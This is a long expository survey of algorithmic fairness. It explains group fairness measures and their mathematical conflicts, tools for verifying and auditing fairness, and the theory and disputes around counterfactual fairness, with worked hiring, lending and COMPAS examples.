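Software can treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still produce very unequal results for groups, as the hiring program that never reads ethnicity does. To rule out such a gap, one must first decide what should be equal and then state that equality as a population property.

### Equal in what respect

Suppose that a lender's software approves or declines each applicant, and that each applicant either would repay or would not. Write *Ŷ* = 1 for an approval and *Y* = 1 for a person who would repay. Most group measures require one of these to be the same for every group:

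- *Demographic parity*: the approval rate, Pr[*Ŷ* = 1].
- *Equal error rates*, also known as equalized odds: the *true positive rate*, Pr[*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1], and the *false positive rate*, Pr[*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0].
- *Equal predictive value*: the share of approved applicants who repay, Pr[*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1].

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that demographic parity holds exactly when each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. This idea of a fair share appeals to people who think that the groups don't differ in what matters, or that any difference comes from past injustice that a lender should not pass on. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects demographic parity to John Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects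 whatever their background. That principle supports equal approval rates only if talent and ambition are equally common in both groups.

Equal error rates are meant to keep the burden of mistakes from falling more heavily on one group. For example, a woman who would repay a loan should be as likely to get it as a man who would. Requiring only that true positive rates be equal is called *equal opportunity*.

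Equal predictive value means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. If 95% of approved women repay and only 85% of approved men do, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard.

The measures also need different data. A lender can check demographic parity from its decisions and the applicants' groups. It must wait to see who repays before it can check predictive value. It can't observe its error rates, because it never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid.

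### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the labels were about equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova explained why both claims can be true.

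Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, and *Y* = 1 means the person reoffends. A group's *base rate*, *p*, is the share of its members who reoffend. TPR, FPR and PPV stand for true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value.

1. In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the program labels *Np* × TPR of them high risk.
2. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is *Np* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
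3. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. Suppose that both quantities are 0.7 and that the base rates are 50% and 20%. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
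|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong labels | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk. The program can't avoid this disparity unless it never labels a non-reoffender high-risk or never identifies a reoffender. It also labels 50% of one group and 20% of the other high-risk, which violates demographic parity.

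Demographic parity and equal error rates conflict in a similar way. The share of a group that gets the label is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, this share is the same for both only if TPR = FPR. The program would then be just as likely to label someone who won't reoffend as someone who will, which makes the label useless for predicting reoffending.

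The derivation uses only counts of people, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. It proves that no useful but imperfect predictor can satisfy all these equalities when base rates differ. It doesn't show which equality to give up, or that giving one up is unfair. The base rates are also open to dispute, because courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a program can have equal predictive value for arrests but not for crimes.

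### Coins and people

Chouldechova's result is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires the equalities in question. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require them. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads if the labeled chance is above one half. It ignores the room and uses the best possible evidence about each person, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

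Suppose room A has ten coins with a 0.8 chance of heads and ten with a 0.2 chance, while room B has ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.4. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, and the program predicts heads ten times in each. Eight of those predictions are right in room A and six in room B, so predictive value differs. Of the ten people in each room whose coins land tails, the program wrongly predicted heads for two in room A and four in room B, so the false positive rates are 20% and 40%. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain these gaps. If two people in room A each replace a 0.2 coin with a 0.8 coin, the program predicts heads more often there than in room B, so demographic parity fails too.

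Hedden concludes that none of these equalities is necessary for fairness. The one common measure his example doesn't rule out is *calibration within groups*, which requires that, among the people in a group who get a score of 0.6, 60% have the predicted outcome. If he is right, fairness doesn't require the equalities that Chouldechova proved can't all hold.

In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply that a coin's label describes only that coin, while most real predictions about people come from data on other, similar people. A borrower who would have repaid can lose a loan because of what people like her did. They consider this morally different from the coin case, so fairness may require a measure for loans that it doesn't require for coins. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), Eva defends another statistical condition, that the difference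 between two groups' average risk scores should match the difference between their base rates.

The coin example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It is less useful for defending a particular lender, because it assumes that the labels contain everything worth knowing. Suppose a lender has little credit data on one group and gives all its members a score of 0.6, when half have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.3 chance. The scores are calibrated, but the lender's failure to find out more hurts the good borrowers in that group. A gap in error rates is a reason to look for this kind of problem, even if the gap alone doesn't prove unfairness.

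### Bounding a rate with boxes

To prove that a program satisfies any of these measures, a verifier has to compute probabilities. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that does this by filling the space of possible applicants with boxes. It uses a constraint solver to find a box in which the program gives everyone the same answer, then computes the probability that an applicant falls in that box.

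For the hiring program and applicants outside the minority, four such boxes are:

| Years of experience | College rank | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 | Under 20 | Hire | 4.9% |
| 10 to 15 | Under 15 | Hire | 5.4% |
| Under 10 | Over 15 | Reject | 42.1% |
| 10 to 15 | Over 20 | Reject | 23.6% |

Each probability is easy to compute because the population model draws experience and rank independently. In the first row, the probability is the chance of more than 15 years' experience (0.159) times the chance of a rank under 20 (0.309). The two "hire" boxes prove that the hiring rate is at least 10.3%, and the two "reject" boxes prove that it is at most 34.3%.

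From the same boxes, the minority's hiring rate is between 4.8% and 24.6%. The ratio of the two rates could still be anywhere from 0.14 to 2.4, so the tool keeps adding boxes until the whole range is on one side of the threshold. The finished list of boxes is a proof that others can check without trusting the tool, by confirming that each box gets one answer and adding up the probabilities.

FairSquare disproves the property for this program. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the program to multiply experience by five before subtracting college rank, and FairSquare proved that the ratio exceeds 0.9. But the cut-off stayed the same, so the new program hires about 87% of non-minority applicants and 82% of minority applicants. Most of the improvement in the ratio came from hiring so many applicants. If the employer raised the cut-off until it again hired 18.6% of non-minority applicants,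 the ratio would be about 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule.

FairSquare's main test had 39 problems, each pairing one of 13 small programs for predicting income with one of three population models. The tool settled 32 within its time limits, proving the property for 21 and disproving it for 11. None of the neural networks among the programs had more than two hidden neurons.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) keeps the boxes but replaces the constraint solver with faster bounding and splitting, much as in the one-neuron example. Its tool, PV, works on the most probable undecided boxes first. On small networks from FairSquare's tests, PV typically took 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare.

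They also built a harder test from US census data, in which PV must prove or disprove demographic parity between men and women for networks with ten neurons and up to eight inputs. PV needed less than 30 minutes with seven inputs. With eight, which allow 2.4 billion possible applicants, it did not finish within an hour. The size of the network mattered much less. With four inputs, PV took about as long on a network of 10,000 neurons as on a small one, though the larger networks predicted no better and may have learned equally simple rules.

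PV's bounds are certain in exact arithmetic, but Boetius and colleagues did not account for the computer's rounding errors. They also tested PV only on models with far fewer inputs than the thirty a lender might use. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still list scale as an important challenge for methods with exact guarantees.

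### Searching for the worst-treated group

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) computes the rates with logic instead of geometry. It translates a classifier into a formula about yes/no facts and gives each fact a probability. A *stochastic satisfiability* solver computes how likely the formula is to be true when some of the facts are random, whereas an ordinary satisfiability solver looks for one combination of facts that makes a formula true.

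In their example, a decision tree approves people for health insurance. Fit applicants need an income above a low threshold, and less fit applicants need one above a high threshold. With *F* for "fit", *I* for "above the low threshold" and *J* for "above the high threshold", the tree approves anyone who satisfies

(not *F* or *I*) and (*F* or *J*).

Among people under 40, the probabilities of *F*, *I* and *J* are 0.82, 0.88 and 0.01, so the approval rate is 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.72. Among people over 40, they are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.18, so the rate is only about 0.19, even though the tree does not use age as an input.

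The method is particularly useful when there are many groups. A lender may be fair to women and to Black applicants overall but not to Black women, and ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 combinations. Justicia can use the solver to find the attributes that make approval most or least likely, instead of computing each rate separately. Ghosh and colleagues report that Justicia is faster and more accurate than earlier tools. However, smaller groups usually have less data for estimating the probabilities in the formula.

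### Estimating a rate from samples

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that gives up certainty so that it can check larger programs. VeriFair draws random applicants from the population model, runs the software on them and counts the approvals, so it needs no access to the code.

The number of samples depends on how accurate the estimate has to be. Let *r* be a group's true approval rate and *r̂* the rate among *n* independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives

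Pr[|*r̂* − *r*| > *ε*] ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689/0.0008 ≈ 4,611.1.

An auditor therefore needs 4,612 decisions, however large the software is, as with the certificates for language models. This number grows slowly as the auditor demands more confidence, so reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in ten billion takes only 29,649 decisions. It grows faster with the accuracy required, and halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples it.

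These figures are for one group. Comparing two groups with 95% overall confidence takes 5,478 samples from each, because either estimate could be wrong. If 16% of applicants belong to the minority, the auditor has to sample about 34,000 applicants to find that many minority members.

The formula also assumes that the auditor fixes *n* in advance. If she checks after every sample and stops as soon as the result looks clear, she has more chances to be wrong. Because the number of samples it will need isn't known beforehand, VeriFair uses an *adaptive* inequality, which stays valid however often one checks. This inequality gives a wider margin for the same number of samples. With 95% confidence, 4,612 samples give a margin of about 0.036, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 15,500.

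VeriFair settled all 39 problems in its version of the FairSquare test, each within 200 seconds, while FairSquare timed out on four. Bastani and colleagues then tried VeriFair on a network that recognizes drawings of dogs. Equal opportunity required the network to recognize dog drawings from outside the United States at no less than 85% of the rate for American ones. The actual ratio was about 59%, and VeriFair disproved the property in about ten minutes, with at most a one in ten billion chance of error.

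A second neural network generated the drawings and served as the population model. Together the two networks had about 16 million parameters, while the largest network in the FairSquare test had 37 parameters. The tiny chance of error applies only to the generated drawings, so if the generator poorly imitates how people from other countries draw dogs, the result could be wrong about drawings by real people.

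Sampling is slow when the true ratio is very close to the threshold. With the threshold at 60% instead of 85%, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 59% it had not produced an answer after 96 hours. Box methods have the same problem because they also must narrow a range until it excludes the threshold.

### Choosing the population

All these methods assume a population model that somebody chose, and a different choice can reverse the result. If minority applicants' colleges ranked 1.5 places lower on average in the hiring example's model, instead of 5, the ratio of hiring rates would rise from 0.48 to about 0.82, and the same program would pass the four-fifths rule.

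One of the three population models in FairSquare's experiments made the extreme assumption that all features were independent, so sex carried no information about education or working hours. Under that model, a program that doesn't read sex selects men and women at equal rates by construction, and every result FairSquare reached was "fair". It proved a small decision tree fair under this model but unfair under the other two, which allowed features to be correlated. Similarly, in Justicia's insurance example, the calculated approval rate is 0.43 for both age groups if one ignores how fitness and income vary with age.

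Assuming independence makes the mathematics easier. PV can use only distributions for which the probability of a box is easy to compute, or which it can transform into such a distribution. VeriFair accepts any program that can generate applicants, but someone still has to fit that program to data and justify it.

Measures that depend on merit also require the model to specify who is qualified. In one set of FairSquare's tests, everyone counted as qualified, and in the other, everyone aged 18 or over did. These definitions were enough to test the tool, but a proof of equal hiring rates among adults wouldn't satisfy an employer who thinks the groups differ in skill.

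If a government agency published the population model, as Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested, companies could no longer choose a convenient one. But a model based on census data describes residents, and a company's applicants are not a random sample of residents. Advertising a job on a website that mostly men visit changes who applies, which may change the selection rates.

### A dataset, a distribution or decisions in use

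An auditor can avoid a population model by using a list of real people. She runs the software on, say, 10,000 past applicants and counts the approvals in each group. The result is exact, but only for those 10,000 people. Hoeffding's inequality can extend it to a statistical guarantee about the whole distribution of future applicants. This requires that the list be a random sample from that distribution and have had no influence on the software, which rules out any list the developer saw first.

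This gap has turned up in cryptographic auditing, which offers unusually strong guarantees. Cryptographers have designed schemes that let a company prove that a model passes an audit without revealing the model, and then prove that it is using the same model for its customers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to models that pass the audit but behave differently on fresh data. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the audit data are public. The six include two of the three schemes for certifying group measures.

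The cryptography was sound, and the certificates were correct for the audit data. As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose auditing each model on fresh data that are independent of the model and its training data. That rules out well-known public datasets, and an auditor can't reuse a private one once companies have learned what is in it.

Even a valid guarantee about a distribution stops applying when the applicants change or the company retrains its model. VeriFair can instead monitor real decisions by treating each new applicant as a sample, which requires no population model. But an unfair system may affect many people before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

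*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests an alarm that tolerates a gap of up to 0.11 between groups' selection rates, adds up any excess over time, and goes off when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 adds 0.02 at each check, so the alarm goes off at the sixth. The test is evidence that the alarm works as designed, but it used simulated changes whose size Narla set in advance, so it doesn't show how often real systems drift.

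The same study gives another reason to keep measuring selection rates. Narla used a standard tool that adjusts each group's cut-off to equalize these rates. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. The five failures among the larger gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data.

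Monitoring also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In the EU, data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias while a high-risk system is in development, but He and colleagues point out that this exception doesn't cover monitoring after release. Applicants' consent is a doubtful legal basis for processing this data, because people may fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

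In their solution for the European job platform, an independent third party asks applicants for this information only after they know the outcome. The third party and the platform then compute the selection rates together, using a cryptographic method that hides each person's answers from the platform. Participation is voluntary, so those who answer may not be typical of all applicants.

The samples also accumulate slowly. An employer that receives 200 applications a month from a minority group, and knows every applicant's group, needs about 23 months to collect the 4,612 decisions required to estimate that group's selection rate to within two percentage points.

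## Stating that a person would have been treated the same with another race or sex

Equal selection rates don't show how a particular applicant would have fared in another group. Someone who suspects discrimination usually wants to know whether the employer would have hired her if she had been white, or a man. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) turns this question into a formal property. A decision about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different and the person's other features changed accordingly.

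The last condition separates this property from non-use, where only the attribute changes. If belonging to a minority led an applicant to a lower-ranked college, counterfactual fairness compares her with a version of herself who went to a higher-ranked one.

Researchers disagree about which legal test this definition resembles. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, link it to disparate treatment, while Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, link it to disparate impact. Neither test matches it closely. Disparate treatment law doesn't normally hold an employer responsible for the effect of ethnicity on an applicant's schooling. Disparate impact law lets an employer justify a practice by business need, and the definition has no such exception.

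### Computing what would have happened

The calculation requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and of unobserved factors. For the hiring program that never reads ethnicity, the population model can take this form:

rank = 25 + 5 × minority + *u*₁

experience = 10 + *u*₂

Here "minority" is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. The factors *u*₁ and *u*₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's college rank and years of experience. Both have a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 10 and 5.

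These equations imply more than the statistics, which show only that minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower on average. The first equation also implies that minority status causes the gap and lowers the rank of each minority applicant's college by exactly five places.

Take a minority applicant from the 30th-ranked college with 22 years of experience. The program hires people whose experience minus college rank is greater than −5, and hers is −8, so it rejects her. Kusner and colleagues compute the counterfactual in three steps:

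1. Infer the unobserved factors. Her rank gives 30 = 25 + 5 + *u*₁, so *u*₁ = 0. Her experience gives 22 = 10 + *u*₂, so *u*₂ = 12.
2. Change the attribute. Set "minority" to 0 and leave both factors alone.
3. Recompute its effects. Her college rank becomes 25 and her experience stays at 22. The difference is now −3, and the program hires her.

The program is therefore not counterfactually fair to her, even though it satisfies the non-use property. The same is true for the about 9.6% of minority applicants whose experience minus rank lies between −10 and −5. Slightly more than half of the non-minority applicants the program hires would not have been hired had they belonged to the minority.

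Often the observed features don't determine the unobserved factors exactly, and the first step then yields a probability distribution over them. The general definition therefore compares probabilities. Write *Ŷ*(*a*) for the decision when the attribute is *a* and its effects have run their course. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if

Pr[*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*] = Pr[*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*]

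for every decision *y*, every person with features *x* and attribute *a*, and every other value *a′*. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because the comparison is between two versions of one person, not between two people who happen to have the same features.

### Correcting for the attribute's effects

Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the attribute doesn't affect. In the hiring model these are experience and *u*₁. The employer can recover *u*₁ by subtracting five places from each minority applicant's rank before applying the rule. The corrected program would hire the woman above and would hire 18.6% of each group.

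However, the program has to read ethnicity to do this. A minority applicant and a non-minority applicant with the same rank (30) and experience (22 years) now get different answers, so the program violates non-use. The correction resembles the lower pass mark for women that US law forbids in employment tests. In this model, an employer that prefers graduates of better colleges can't satisfy both properties.

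The same thing happens in an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With *A* for race, *U* for aggressiveness, *X* for the preference for red and *Y* for accidents, suppose that

*X* = *αA* + *βU* and *Y* = *γU*.

An insurer that predicts accidents from *X* alone will overcharge members of that race. If it fits a standard regression to both *X* and *A*, it gets

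*Ŷ* = (*γ*/*β*)*X* − (*αγ*/*β*)*A* = *γU*,

in which race has cancelled out. Leaving race out of the data makes this insurer's prices less fair.

In practice, the developer doesn't have the equations. Kusner and colleagues offer three ways to proceed, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. The developer can use only observed features that the attribute doesn't affect, posit an unobserved cause and estimate it, or subtract an estimated group effect from each feature, as in the hiring example.

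They tried these methods on data about 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect both inputs, so the first method had no inputs it could use. For the second, they assumed that a variable called "knowledge" influences college grades, test scores and first-year grades. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model that used all the inputs, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that ignored race and sex. It was 0.929 for the model based on knowledge and 0.918 for the one that subtracted group effects.

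This modest loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex distort the first-year grades too, so a fair model should predict them somewhat worse. They also found that the two ordinary models' predictions shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex did. This result depends on the accuracy of their own causal model, which they used to generate the changed records.

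### One name for two properties

The verifier FairNNV also reports scores for "counterfactual fairness", but it takes none of these steps. Its documentation, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, uses the term to mean the non-use property, checked one person at a time.

Even two papers about Kusner's definition at some point describe it similarly, as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a way to measure it, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) criticises it.

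Neither property implies the other. The original hiring program would get a perfect score from FairNNV, yet it violates Kusner's definition for 9.6% of minority applicants. The corrected program satisfies Kusner's definition if the equations are right, but about 13% of all applicants would get a different decision if their ethnicity were switched and their college rank stayed the same.

The simple switch needs no causal model, and FairNNV checks each person in under a second. But the switch ignores any effect of the attribute on education, pay, career breaks or criminal record, and those effects are the reason for asking the counterfactual question. A bank that reads "verified counterfactually fair" on a product sheet could easily believe that someone had checked for these effects.

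### Choosing which effects count

Some researchers think a decision-maker need not cancel every effect of sex or race. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Women had applied to more competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues consider the resulting gap acceptable if the applicants' choices were their own.

They therefore define a *path-dependent* version of the property. The user lists the causal paths from the attribute to the decision that count as unfair. Only features on these paths change with the attribute, and the rest keep their actual values. In the Berkeley example, a woman keeps her choice of department, and the question is whether that department would have admitted her if she had been a man. Kilbertus and colleagues make the same judgement when they label department a resolving variable.

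The user can also allow the direct path and prohibit an indirect one. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of a college where race influences test scores through unequal access to test preparation. The college openly considers race as part of affirmative action but wants to remove this indirect influence.

If the user excuses every feature, all of them keep their actual values and the property becomes non-use. FairNNV's check is therefore the right one for someone who believes that every effect of sex or race on a person's other features is acceptable. Few people who buy a fairness certificate will realise that they are adopting this substantive moral position.

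Excusing features can also make the property easier to test. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that the path-dependent version requires admission to be statistically independent of sex within each department, which anyone can check from the records. The test assumes that no hidden factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. In the 1970s, the statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in the original Berkeley analysis. For example, if the women who applied to a competitive department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there would conceal discrimination.

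Bhadane and colleagues also devised a test that allows for such a factor. It uses inequalities that the data must satisfy if sex has no direct effect on admission. A violation is evidence of discrimination, but the absence of violations doesn't rule it out.

### A correlation nobody can observe

The verdict on the hiring program depended on the assumption that minority status sets everyone back exactly five places. Each person has only one ethnicity and went to college under it, so no dataset can confirm this. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) how much such verdicts depend on assumptions like this one. Silva gives each person two *potential outcomes*, one for each value of the attribute. Data on the two groups determine the average and spread of each potential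 outcome, but not the correlation *ρ* between them, which measures how far the people who would do well in one group are those who would do well in the other.

In the hiring example, the potential outcomes are the college ranks a person would have as a member of the minority and as a nonmember. These average 30 and 25, each with a standard deviation of 10. The rejected applicant's rank of 30 is average for her group. If the two ranks are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, the rank she would have had as a nonmember has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10√(1 − *ρ*²). With 22 years of experience, she would have needed a rank below 27 to get the job.

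| Correlation *ρ* | Standard deviation of her other rank | Chance that the program would have hired her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 59% |
| 0 | 10 | 58% |

All four rows fit the same data perfectly. Even an impossible experiment that assigned ethnicity at random at birth wouldn't distinguish them, since each person would still have only one ethnicity and one college.

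The result for the corrected program depends even more on *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1, the program treats every applicant as it would have in the other group. If *ρ* is 0.5, it still hires 18.6% of each group, but about 19% of all applicants would have received the opposite decision in the other group. No one can measure *ρ*, so anyone who certifies the program as counterfactually fair is relying on an assumption about its value.

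### Bounds in place of a verdict

Data that don't determine a quantity may still limit it. If the unobserved factors are equally distributed in both groups, 18.6% of minority applicants would have got the job had they not belonged to the minority, while 9.0% actually get it. So between 9.6% and 18.6% of them lose the job because of their ethnicity, whatever *ρ* is, which is enough to prove that the original program is unfair. For the corrected program, whose hiring rates are equal, the same reasoning gives a range from 0 to 18.6%, so the data can't prove that it is fair.

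Rho and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning for more complicated cases. An algorithm finds the causal diagrams compatible with the data, and the analysts use background knowledge to narrow them down. A second algorithm samples thousands of structural causal models that fit the diagram and the data, and computes the counterfactual effect in each. The method returns the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

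They applied the method to the COMPAS reoffending scores, reducing each variable to two values and counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows by how many percentage points changing a defendant's age or sex would change their probability of a high score.

| Change | Charge and previous offences | Effect | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanor, more than two | +2.9 to +36.7 | 33.8 |
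| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony, more than two | +1.2 to +25.4 | 24.2 |
| Woman to man | Misdemeanor, two or fewer | +7.9 to +47.4 | 39.4 |
| Woman to man | Felony, two or fewer | −6.3 to +31.0 | 37.2 |
| Woman to man | Misdemeanor, more than two | −35.6 to +6.6 | 42.1 |
| Woman to man | Felony, more than two | −40.8 to −2.0 | 38.8 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, which is evidence that COMPAS isn't counterfactually fair for those defendants. But the intervals are so wide that the effect could be very small or very large. The algorithm also did not reach an answer for young defendants with two or fewer previous offences.

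The calculated effect of race is exactly zero because the causal diagram contains no path by which race affects the score, either directly or through a person's record. Yet African-American defendants in the data were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to unobserved factors associated with race, and estimate that this "spurious" effect lies between 23.5 and 27.7 points. That interval is only 4.2 points wide, but the spurious effect is not a measure of counterfactual fairness.

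Someone who believes that the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would draw an arrow from race to previous offences, and the result of zero would no longer follow. Rho and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, and argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair too.

Bellot and colleagues consider how much an observer can learn about an AI system's internal model of the world from the system's behaviour if she assumes nothing about the causal structure. Their theorems assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's own decisions, and that the observer sees those decisions and how well they turn out on a scale from 0 to 1. The *counterfactual fairness gap* is how much the expected result would have changed, according to the internal model, if a person's protected attribute had been different.

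If the average result for people of this kind is *m*, the gap can be anything from −*m* to 1 − *m*. With an average of 0.7, it is between −0.7 and 0.3. The interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero, so no amount of observation can show whether the internal model treats the two versions of a person alike.

Observation does narrow the range of possible values for the direct discrimination gap, which holds all other features fixed. The improvement is slight, although Bellot and colleagues present it as a contrast. Their formulas imply that the interval's width is 2 minus the share of cases that have the features in question. For features found in 10% of cases, the width is 1.9 out of a possible 2. The interval also always contains zero. To learn more, an observer needs either causal assumptions or access to the system's internal workings.

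### Whether the property reduces to demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness is meant to protect individuals, unlike demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that this difference isn't real, because a program that satisfies either property can be made to satisfy the other.

In simple cases, it is uncontroversial that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates. If a decision depends only on unobserved factors, and those are equally distributed in both groups, both groups are selected at the same rate. Auditors can therefore easily detect violations by checking for unequal rates. Berkeley's admissions fail the basic version of counterfactual fairness because their rates were unequal. Silva adds that the implication can fail for path-dependent versions, or when the decision uses features that are associated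 with the protected attribute but not caused by it.

The dispute is about the other direction. Rosenblatt and Witter start from any program with equal selection rates and reason as follows:

1. Declare the program's output to be the unobserved factor *u*.
2. Define a new program that returns *u*.
3. Changing the protected attribute leaves *u* alone, so the new program's answer stays the same.

Suppose an employer hires the best 18.6% of non-minority applicants and hires 18.6% of minority applicants at random. The selection rates are equal, so by this argument the employer is counterfactually fair, even though a well-qualified minority applicant would almost certainly have got the job as a non-minority applicant.

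Silva objects that calling a number an unobserved factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. The corrected hiring program is a counterexample to the claimed equivalence, because it has equal selection rates for every value of *ρ* but is counterfactually fair only when *ρ* is 1. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that the implication can fail for a fixed causal model. Their theorem applies when they "can build a causal model of our choice".

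The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about who gets to supply the causal model. Silva is more convincing about what the definition means, but Rosenblatt and Witter have found a weakness in using it as a standard for certification. A company that may choose its causal model after building its software can certify any software with equal selection rates. The certificate is meaningful only if the company supports its model with evidence that doesn't depend on the software.

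Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods, which rescale each group's predictions to a common distribution, beat Kusner and colleagues' three methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. The comparison is flawed for at least one of the three, because Kusner's first method uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, whereas their version used every feature except the attribute itself. Silva calls the two approaches diametrically opposed.

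### What the property costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what would happen if a college adopted counterfactual fairness as a rule. They simulate 100,000 applicants whose race affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect their preparation and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score, and has a limited number of places. They then consider everyone who wants more of the admitted students to graduate and gives some weight, large or small, to admitting more students from the disadvantaged group.

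All these people would reject the counterfactually fair policy, because another policy with the same number of places produces both more graduates and a more diverse class. Economists call a policy *Pareto dominated* when an alternative is at least as good for everyone concerned and better for someone. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness or its path-specific versions are Pareto dominated in almost every population, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero. Their theorem requires, among other things, that a person's actual score doesn't exactly determine the score they would have had with another race or sex.

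In the simulation, counterfactual fairness leaves the college no option but a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. The proof is short:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Had her race been different, she might have had any of several test scores. Fairness requires her chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does. If she might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance.
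4. The members of her own group might each have been one of those people, so they must have the maximum chance too.

Nilforoshan and colleagues note that the argument fails if a change of race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The corrected hiring program relies on this exception, since each minority applicant loses exactly five places. If *ρ* is even slightly below 1, the lottery argument applies to college rank. The employer would then have to ignore college rank, but could still select on experience, which ethnicity doesn't affect in this model.

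Estimating an unobserved factor such as "knowledge" from test scores doesn't avoid the problem, because the decision still depends on those scores, which would have been different with another race or sex. Requiring only approximate fairness is more promising. Kusner and colleagues point to their follow-up work, which requires decisions to be approximately fair in several rival causal models at once.

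The Pareto dominance result matters only to people who judge an admissions policy by the number of graduates and the diversity it produces. Someone who thinks a college owes each applicant a decision free from the effects of race might accept fewer graduates to get one. The lottery is harder to accept, because people who ask for this property generally want the college to recognise talent that discrimination has hidden, and a lottery ignores talent.

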